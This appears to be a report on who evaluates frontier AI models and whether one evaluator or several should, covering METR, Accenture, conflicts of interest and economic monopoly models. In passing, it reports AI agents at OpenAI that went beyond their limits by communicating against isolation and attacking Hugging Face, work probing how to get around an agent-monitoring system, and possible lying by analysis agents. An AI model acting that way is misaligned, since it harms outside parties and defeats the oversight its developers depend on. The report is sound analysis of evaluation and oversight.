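# One privileged AI evaluator or several competing ones: the market structure of third-party AI evaluation

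## What AI evaluators do and how one could be privileged

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations that test AI models or review developers' safety practices, and that are not owned or run by the developers they evaluate. They include nonprofits, commercial firms and government institutes. Developers also test their own models, but they have a commercial interest in the results and keep much of the evidence secret. An outside evaluator with access to that evidence can examine it and publish a conclusion. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise among the possible benefits of third-party evaluation, but warns that tests that reliably measure what the tester wants to know are still notoriously difficult to build.

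By the autumn of 2026, the choice of evaluator had become a political matter in the United States. Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that companies and officials were racing to settle who would be "anointed", and that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing groups were too close to the leading developers. One possible outcome is exclusive standing, where a rule or agreement lets only one evaluator's results count or gives only one evaluator access. That evaluator might well be the first to build the tests and win the developers' trust. The alternative is to let rival evaluators do the same work.

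### Four kinds of evaluation

A capability test measures what a model can do. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions. The tasks were not hard enough to show the limits of the model's abilities. Relying partly on extra information from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

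Other evaluations start from the developer's own account of the danger. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) checked the August 2026 report's section on AI systems that do AI research. METR saw a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

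An incident investigation reconstructs how something went wrong. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety research group, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or planned fixes.

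A compliance audit checks a company or product against a fixed rule or standard. The clearest existing example is in hiring, where the firm BABL AI audits automated employment decision tools, the software that helps employers screen applicants, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), on turning AI assurance into a profession. Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a 2026 typology, still lists compliance reviews of the companies that make the most advanced models as a proposal.

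Writers on AI evaluation use its basic terms inconsistently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming a particular claim, "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system or organisation, and "assessment" for either or both. It defines an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives assurance that a company's information is accurate or that the company meets the relevant standards. Buck instead distinguishes between generating facts and analysing evidence, which require different skills, and finds it odd that so much writing on the subject conflates them. In Buck's example, the people who try to break into a company's network have no particular need to work for the organisation that writes the overall assessment. If that is right, an evaluator could dominate one of these activities without doing the other.

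### Infrastructure and services

Each of these reports is an evaluation service, meaning an assessment of a particular model or developer. To produce it, an evaluator relies on evaluation infrastructure, which it can reuse for other assessments. This infrastructure includes test suites, data on how humans perform at the same tasks, the software that runs the tests, secure facilities and the agreements that grant access.

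Different organisations can supply the infrastructure and the service. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues distinguish developing an evaluation from conducting it and interpreting the result. Development means working out how a harm might come about, turning that into questions a test can answer, and deciding how to score the answers. It can also include finding ways to draw out a model's full abilities. Some tests are "model neutral", so their developers don't need access to the particular models later tested. One body could therefore own the only respected test suite while a dozen firms ran it, much as an examination board sets a paper that many schools administer. Alternatively, many groups might write tests while only one had the security arrangements and on-site access at the company to run them on an unreleased model.

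The separation is only partial. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that interpreting a result correctly can require detailed knowledge of how the test was developed. A firm that runs someone else's tests may therefore be a poorer judge of the results than the firm that wrote the tests. Some methods also need to be adjusted by hand for each model, which requires about as much access as conducting the evaluation.

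Test suites also become less useful as models improve. METR could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities with its 38 tasks, and said it would have to develop more hard ones to do so. A monopoly over a test suite is worth little once models pass everything in it. Access agreements and working relationships do not become obsolete in the same way, so they are the more likely source of lasting advantage.

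Developers hold some of the infrastructure that evaluations need. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. Outsiders reviewed the company's methods and results but did not run the experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says this was because the work needed equipment and expertise not commonly available outside major AI laboratories. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure, but admitting more evaluators would not have given any of them the means to repeat the experiments.

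### How an evaluator could hold a privileged position

The strongest form of privilege would be an exclusive legal licence, under which a statute or regulator would recognise only one evaluator's findings. No private evaluator of the most advanced models appears to hold one. To admit competitors, the law would have to let a regulator license any applicant that meets a set standard and give all licensed evaluators' findings the same legal effect.

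An evaluator can have sole access to a developer's unreleased models without any law granting it. Brundage and colleagues describe how developers grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. An evaluator without such a contract can test only released models. A competitor would get access only if the developer signed a second contract, by choice or because a law required it. That contract would do little for competition if it gave the competitor a later version of the model, less time with it, or no access to the developer's internal records.

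The leading companies have been moving away from exclusivity. Their newest arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator that works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and was in early talks with several other organisations. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It is less clear whether embedded evaluators at the same company see the same information. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards yet exist for what information embedded evaluators should get or how they should report.

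A weaker privilege comes from being mentioned in a law, an official list or a technical standard. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission was building a network of model evaluators to help define how evaluation should work under the EU's AI Act. The Commission might also use the network to draw up a shortlist of "qualified" reviewers whom it and companies could hire. No evaluator on such a list would have a monopoly, but one left off it might struggle to find work. A standard that required a particular test suite would also favour the suite's owner, even if other firms did the testing. Admitting competitors would mean publishing the list's criteria and letting anyone apply, or having the standard specify what a test must measure rather than which test to use.

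Finally, an evaluator may dominate without any rule that favours it. Developers know its staff, officials recognise its name, and new results are easiest to interpret alongside its earlier ones. Rivals are already free to enter, but to compete they would need shared test suites and human comparison data, money, and users of the results who take their reports seriously. The last of these is hard to secure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results difficult to compare. A newcomer therefore cannot easily prove that its work is as good as the incumbent's.

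These forms are listed in order of legal force, but their practical force may differ. A standard, which a committee can amend, is easier to change than a habit of using one evaluator. The weaker forms may also grow into stronger ones. In 2026, American companies were choosing their evaluators while they waited for Congress or the White House to act, and lawmakers who eventually want to name an evaluator in law will probably look first at those already doing the work.

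### Who chooses, who pays and who relies on the result

AI evaluation differs from most markets, where the buyer chooses, pays for and uses the product. The company being evaluated usually chooses the evaluator and often pays for the evaluation, while many of the people who need the result do neither.

Safety testing depends on developers' voluntary cooperation with outside evaluators, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Developers can also limit the scope of the work, as OpenAI did when it set the range of dates that the Hugging Face investigators were to cover. Where several evaluators are available, a developer can pick the one it expects to be most favourable, a practice known as evaluator shopping. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent it. Having only one evaluator would make evaluator shopping impossible, but it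 would leave everyone without a second opinion. A government could also choose the evaluator instead of the developer, which would make the number of evaluators matter less for this problem.

Evaluators get funding in several ways. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that an evaluator that needs continuing demand from the companies it examines has a reason to please them.

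Refusing a fee does not fully remove that reason. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. METR said in a footnote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. It knew while drafting the report that it might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and said this influenced judgement calls about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but the footnote suggests that continued access can influence an evaluator much as a fee would.

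Developers also influence what evaluators publish. OpenAI reviews and approves publications by its outside assessors, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had occurred. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers advance. The number of evaluators matters most to outsiders when evidence is withheld in this way, because they cannot check the argument themselves and have to rely on the evaluator's reputation or on the agreement of a second evaluator who has seen the same material.

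Those outsiders want different things. A government may want to know whether a company has kept to a rule. Business customers, investors and insurers want an assessment they can share, so that they don't each have to test the model themselves, and the public has an interest in knowing whether a model is dangerous. The developer wants to find problems before release, and several evaluators with different methods are more useful for that than one. A customer comparing two models would prefer that all evaluators use the same method. Some users may also want more than evaluation can give. In its early days, UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, considered the science not yet mature enough for an independent evaluation to certify a model as safe, and offered its tests as a snapshot of capabilities and weaknesses.

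### Four positions

Few people explicitly argue that one private organisation should be the exclusive evaluator of AI. An early forum discussion, *Would more model evals teams be good?*, opened with the worry that competing evaluators would race to the bottom, with the most lenient winning the customers. One commenter nevertheless opposed a monopoly, doubting that the field would ever coordinate on a single evaluator and expecting competing teams to develop better methods anyway. Brundage and colleagues want many private auditors under one "auditor of auditors", and Thurnherr and colleagues recommend a market with accreditation and public tools. This report must therefore draw part of the case for exclusivity from economics and the experience of other fields.

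The four positions are these:

- Natural monopoly: one provider can serve the whole market at lower total cost than two or more, so rival evaluators would duplicate expensive work.
- Historical priority: the evaluator that first built the tests and won access deserves special standing because it was first.
- Licensed competition: government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private evaluators, which compete to check whether developers achieve them.
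- A shared public layer: evaluators compete to provide services, but all of them draw on common, publicly supported infrastructure.

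## Who evaluates the leading AI models in 2026

How much the choice between these positions matters depends partly on how concentrated the field already is. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. It traces every evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations in-house, which leaves about 166 by outsiders. The same outside organisations appear in different developers' cards, and some get money from developers they help to evaluate. A small set of foundations, companies and governments funds the evaluations, and this funding is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

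The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it omits confidential tests, unnamed donors and work that never reaches a system card. The real outside share could be higher or lower than 32%, because developers don't publish all their own tests either. An afternoon's benchmark run would also count the same as three weeks on a developer's premises, so the total doesn't measure how deep each evaluation went.

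Anyone can test an AI model once it is on sale. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard, gathered 449 reports on leading models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published since March 2023. Far fewer organisations have access to unreleased models, internal records and the people who build the models. METR appears to have had more of this access than any other private evaluator.

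### METR's position

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate organisation, and took its present name that December. It is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR is still small. It tells the press it has about 35 employees, and its website listed 25 technical staff in November 2026. Money is less of a constraint than it was, as METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026.

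METR is funded mainly by donations. It accepts no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Barnes, METR's founder, once described an earlier, looser rule, under which it was open to gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half its funding. Its donors now include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Developers do give it free use of their models for research, engineering and evaluations.

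METR got its broadest access in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, agreed with each on what it could disclose, and then wrote a public report covering all four. The developers had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier agreements that required METR to submit reports for approval.

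The other terms favoured the developers. Any of them could withdraw silently before approving the release of non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew. Each could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself, and METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it was slower to contest redactions because it wanted to keep good relations. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A government or customer choosing between developers would want those comparisons, but a second evaluator that depended on the same voluntary access would have the same reason to avoid them.

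The Hugging Face investigation gave the developer more control. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. But OpenAI, which had planned for two days on site, twice invited the investigators back after they pointed out gaps in the data. METR thought the extra data greatly strengthened the report.

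An evaluator that refuses a developer's money may still depend on the developer's product to do its work. The three investigators could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Other copies of that model had used the unsanctioned message board. METR noticed no specific case of the analysis agents lying, but said it could not rule it out.

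Since October, METR has also had a team inside Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), though it can require some redactions. Three weeks later, METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research appeared with heavy redactions. METR included a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

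METR has worked inside OpenAI too. In a project published in October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks looking for ways around OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic earlier in the year.

### New entrants in the autumn

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator before it named METR. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower AI development and promised to embed outside evaluators to make the company's commitments verifiable. Six days later Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work and will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended, and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture are each expected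 to contribute $1 billion, which is for building capacity and is not simply Accenture's fee. Each share is about fourteen times what METR raised in the six months to August.

SecureBio, which Anthropic added in October, specialises in biological risks. Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face, whose experience as the victim of the July attack would be an unusual qualification. In November, OpenAI named three organisations alongside METR: Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people; Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings; and Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory.

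The two developers had named six outside evaluators between them in about two months, and only METR was on both lists. These evaluators compete less than their number suggests because their expertise differs. SecureBio knows biology and Goodfire knows what happens inside a model, so neither can replace the other, and a developer could hire both without either having a rival. The closest thing to direct competition is at Anthropic, where METR and Accenture could both assess whether models behave as intended.

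Google and Meta took part in METR's exercise in early 2026, and METR tentatively planned a similar one for late 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024 among its projects. It also built a software engineering benchmark for METR, so the outside organisations are sometimes one another's customers. None of these arrangements provides the continuing access that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI have chosen embedded evaluators.

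### The case against METR

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the fullest attack on METR's suitability, responded to this comparison and argued that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic.

Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the same rule. Curi reported similar concerns about OpenAI. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently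 joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to join METR.

The financial objection has two parts. The first is that free use of models is a form of payment, since AI companies sell access to them, and METR used a nontrivial amount during the Hugging Face investigation. The second concerns Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI nonprofits. Its main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving also funded the organisation from which METR emerged. METR has mostly cut this tie, but Gyges points out that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving funds. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that this cannot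 be proved. If the grant is part of the $71 million, it is about a seventh of the total.

METR told Axios that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined its board only after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating their models. METR also promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. These answers address the charge about money better than the one about friendship, because readers who know about a friendship still have to guess how much to discount a favourable finding.

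Gyges is also right about scale. Anthropic employs thousands of people. METR has six of its own staff there, roughly a quarter of the technical staff named on its website if all six are technical. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the team it audits. By that standard, METR could not audit even one large developer. METR is hiring, and its *Progress Report* (2026) mentions recruits from leading doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer, but hiring is unlikely to close the gap soon.

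The last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Gyges ranks this below the others, but it matters most for the choice between one evaluator and several. Even if METR moved to another building, stopped accepting free model use and doubled its staff, Anthropic could still end the arrangement. The same would be true of any evaluator without a legal right of access.

Some of this criticism fits Amodei's description of METR better than it fits METR's own account of its work. Nine days after Gyges, Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. Cotra wrote that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to seize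 control. The essay partly corrects the comparison with bank supervisors, which Gyges had accused METR of failing to correct, though Cotra was writing in a personal capacity.

### The same tests applied to Accenture

Accenture's payment arrangement is worse than METR's because Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither source exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

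Accenture also does a great deal of other business with Anthropic, so if it found Anthropic's model Claude unsafe, it would be warning customers about something it sells. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group and agreed to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude. Accenture made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, available to tens of thousands of its developers, in what Amodei called Anthropic's largest deployment of the tool. The companies also agreed to invest together in a centre for designing new products, and they sell a cybersecurity platform, Cyber.AI, that runs on Anthropic's models.

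Anthropic says that an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has many other clients, so losing Anthropic's fee would probably not threaten it. But Accenture has built products and trained tens of thousands of people around Anthropic's models, which makes it hard to call operationally independent of Anthropic.

Accenture also has reasons not to favor Anthropic. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). This gives it an alternative if it falls out with Anthropic, but also a commercial stake in Anthropic's main rival. In May 2026, Anthropic launched a services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, backed by about $1.5 billion. Fortune (2026) described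 the company as a direct competitor to the world's largest consulting firms. Accenture is about to get close to an employee's level of access to Anthropic, which is its supplier, its partner and, in one line of business, its competitor. These relationships could bias Accenture for or against Anthropic.

Accenture has a clear advantage in size. The staff it planned to train on Claude outnumber METR's entire workforce by more than 800 to one, though few of them will know how to evaluate a frontier model. Accenture may also start with fewer friendships inside Anthropic than METR, but that advantage might not last, since embedding tends to create them. Chiodo told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and end up reluctant to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called embedding "an absolute recipe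 for cultural capture". Both were discussing embedded evaluators in general, so their warning applies to METR, Accenture and OpenAI's four evaluators.

Accenture would also lose more than METR if Anthropic ended the evaluation on bad terms. METR would lose a source of evidence, while Accenture could damage a much larger commercial relationship. Still, METR's weakness is mainly social and Accenture's is mainly commercial, so they are less likely to make the same mistake for the same reason. If both saw the same evidence and agreed, their agreement would be stronger evidence than either report alone.

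### Who decides which evaluators count

No private evaluator now has exclusive standing with the leading developers. METR comes closest, since it seems to have worked with more of them, and in greater depth, than its rivals have. But its position depends on a separate, voluntary agreement with each developer. Anthropic and OpenAI decided which evaluators to admit, negotiated what those evaluators could see and kept the right to redact. Both also admitted evaluators other than METR.

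Governments have added to METR's reputation without giving it any right of access to developers. UK AISI helps fund it, the European AI Office pays for its advice, and METR's president testified to the US Senate about AI agent incidents on September 30. At least one government unit uses Hawk, the software METR released for running large numbers of evaluations. These ties make METR a more obvious choice for a developer looking for an evaluator, but they don't oblige a developer to choose it.

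The White House has asked for outside evaluation and left the choice of evaluators to the companies. By mid-October Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says that companies pledged in the accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, a developer could keep this pledge with one evaluator or several, and could choose them itself. This fits what a White House official told Curi in September, that the companies had the most expertise and first needed to agree among themselves on what they wanted.

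Even an evaluator with access to every developer's models would have little power over the response to its findings. The Belfer Center study identified 179 findings, from evaluations published up to August 2026, that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. This is a demanding test, and companies may have fixed some of the problems without announcing it or crediting the evaluator. Of a slightly larger set of 211 findings, 40 led to a documented government policy response, and only one of those responses involved binding action. The study recommends formal procedures for access, company responses and follow-up, modelled on sectors such as drugs, transport and finance. Without such procedures, developers and governments can at most allow an evaluator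 to examine models and, within limits, publish its results.

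## The argument that evaluation is a natural monopoly

If METR and Accenture each write their own tests of whether Anthropic's models behave as intended, somebody pays for two sets of tests. The natural-monopoly argument starts from this duplication and holds that one evaluator would be cheaper than two. The term "natural monopoly" describes a market's costs and demand, not how many firms it has. A natural monopoly may still have five firms, which wastes money, and a market may have only one firm because that firm bought four competitors that the market could have supported.

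### When one provider is cheaper

Joskow (2005), in *Regulation of Natural Monopolies*, states the condition formally. Let C(q) be a firm's cost of producing q units. Suppose k firms with the same costs produce q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₖ, and these amounts add up to the whole demand, Q. One firm is cheaper when

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₖ)

Economists call a cost function with this property subadditive at Q. The simplest example is C = F + cq, where F is a fixed cost and c is the cost of each unit. Every extra firm adds another F to the total cost without reducing the cost of producing the units.

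Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator must build a $20 million test suite before its first evaluation and then spends $1 million on each one. Twelve evaluations cost $32 million from one provider and $52 million, over 60% more, from two providers that each build a suite. The second suite adds $20 million however many evaluations are run, so it matters less in a busier market. At 200 evaluations the totals are $220 million and $240 million, a difference of 9%.

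One provider may also stop being cheaper than two as it grows. Suppose that running q evaluations costs a provider q²/10 million dollars on top of a fixed cost of $20 million, because a growing organisation has to hire less experienced people and manage more of them. For 12 evaluations, one provider is still cheaper, at $34.4 million against $47.2 million for two that split the work. At 20 evaluations the costs are equal, and at 30 one provider costs $110 million and two cost $85 million. Joskow works through a similar case. So AI evaluation could be a natural monopoly while it is small and stop being one as developers release more models.

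### What an evaluator pays for before it starts

Building tasks takes a lot of skilled labour. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company, took 3,000 person-hours for 175 tasks, or about 17 hours each, according to *AgentSynth* (2025). *APEX-Agents* (2026), which tests AI on the work of consultants, bankers and lawyers, used 256 experts with an average of almost 13 years' experience. Some of that labour went into checking the tasks. Experts who had not written or reviewed them did 96 from scratch and found minor problems in 10%.

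Human comparison data costs even more, because evaluators have to pay people to attempt the tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) drew on more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, which took 2,529 hours. METR's researchers still had to estimate how long 21 of the 169 tasks would take, because those tasks had no human result. A co-author, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the human attempts cost over $150,000, or roughly $60 an hour, with additional spending on bounties and infrastructure. Because good tasks are expensive, the team made as few as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

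Longer tasks raise the cost. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Lee suspects that recruiting people would be harder than funding them, since many would have to leave their jobs for a month. Specialised tests need people who are even harder to find. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of experts, paid 24 researchers for 4 to 16 hours of background reading each, a total of 96 to 384 hours before anyone attempted a task.

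These sums are large for a small nonprofit but far below $20 million. With METR's $150,000 as the fixed cost, the formula gives a total of $12.15 million for twelve evaluations from one provider and $12.3 million from two, a difference of about 1%. The $150,000 leaves out salaries, task design and software, but even if the true fixed cost were ten times higher, a second evaluator would add only 11% to the total. Spending on tasks and human comparisons at this scale therefore doesn't make evaluation a natural monopoly.

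The case therefore has to rest on secure facilities, security-cleared staff and access negotiations, and evaluators rarely publish what they spend on these. The $1 billion that Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend suggests a much larger scale, though neither has said how much will go on preparation and how much on evaluations themselves. Access negotiations certainly take effort. In its November report on Anthropic's research, METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what had been redacted. A second evaluator would have to negotiate its own terms, and Anthropic's staff would have to spend time on both negotiations.

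Automation is cutting some of these costs. *AgentSynth* generates a chain of computer-use tasks for about $0.60. *EnactToM* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can keep track of what others know, puts the cost of a usable machine-made task at $1 to $10, even with about twelve candidates discarded for each one kept. Harder evaluations have so far proved difficult to automate. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

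An evaluator also has to pay the fixed cost repeatedly. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. Its next progress report called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated", and in November METR added tasks that take people far longer. If two evaluators each have to rebuild their suites every year, they duplicate work every year, which favours a single provider. But frequent rebuilding also makes it easier for a newcomer to enter, because the newcomer doesn't have to match the incumbent's old tasks.

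### Fewer copies of dangerous tests

Security is another reason to keep the number of evaluators down. A test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen may contain questions and reference answers that would themselves help someone make one. If each organisation with a copy independently has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year, the yearly chance of a leak with five such organisations is nearly 10%.

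Ordinary tests also need to be kept secret, because a developer that has seen the questions can train its model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. Each additional evaluator or developer that handles a test gives it another way to leak.

But counting organisations is a crude way to measure this risk, because tests also leak through the people who write and try them. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* was written by a contributor whose task METR classed as fully private, and it points out that METR could hardly have known if the contributor had reused the idea elsewhere. A sole evaluator that hires 256 outside experts must trust 256 more people. It is also a more valuable target, since a thief would get the only suite and confidential material about every developer.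 If rivals had built different suites, the others would remain usable after a theft.

I think the leak argument justifies letting only a few organisations hold the most hazardous material for biological and cyber-attack tests. It gives little reason to limit who tests a model's programming ability, because a leak there would spoil the test without helping anyone carry out an attack.

### Honesty as a source of monopoly

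Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, reaches the same conclusion without assuming any fixed cost. In this model, a certifier stays honest only if it would lose enough future profit by being dishonest, and sharing the market reduces that profit.

In each period a new producer arrives with one product. Its quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a fully informed buyer would pay that much. The producer knows the quality, but buyers learn it only after using the product. Without certification every product sells for the average, ½, so producers of above-average products are paid less than their products are worth.

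A certifier can inspect the product at cost c, charge a price p and announce the quality. A producer of quality q who pays for certification keeps q − p. One who doesn't pay gets the average value of uncertified products. Producers with quality above 2p gain from certification, so the certifier's demand is 1 − 2p and its expected profit per period is (1 − 2p)(p − c).

The certifier can cheat by offering, before it inspects, to announce the top quality, 1, in return for a bribe. This also saves it the cost of inspection. The most tempting bribe is 1 − p, the most that a producer who would otherwise go uncertified will pay. Strausz multiplies the bribe by λ, a number no greater than 1, because a hidden payment can be worth less to the certifier than it costs the producer. Enron, for example, allegedly rewarded its auditor, Arthur Andersen, with extra work rather than cash. Buyers who discover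 one false certificate never trust that certifier again.

Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. The certifier stays honest when

λ(1 − p) ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c)

The left side is the value of the bribe, and the right side is the present value of all future honest profit. A higher price can reduce the first and increase the second. Honesty may even require a price above the one that maximises a monopolist's profit, because producers who pay more for certificates have less left to offer as a bribe.

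The case for monopoly follows from the same inequality. When several certifiers share the market, each has less future profit to lose, but the bribe stays the same size. At the lowest price that keeps a sole certifier honest, two certifiers would each earn too little for buyers to trust them. Strausz shows that price competition drives the price down to this level, where only one certifier can survive. The cost of each inspection does not fall as a certifier performs more of them, so the economies of scale come entirely from reputation.

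In a simplified version, suppose the whole market yields a profit of 10 a year, the discount factor is 0.8 and a producer offers a bribe of 15. A sole certifier's future profit is then worth 10 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 40. The table shows each certifier's share of that value when equal competitors split the market.

| Certifiers | Yearly profit each | Value today of future profit | Honest when offered 15? |
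|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | 3.3 | 13.3 | No |

In this example two certifiers are as honest as one, so it supports limiting entry rather than a monopoly. A monopoly would be necessary only if the bribe were between 20 and 40. Above 40 even a monopolist would cheat, and an AI developer facing a delay to its main product might well have more at stake than an evaluator's lifetime fees. But if price competition cut the two certifiers' combined profit from 10 to 7, each would have a future worth 14 and would take the bribe in the example.

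### How well the model fits AI

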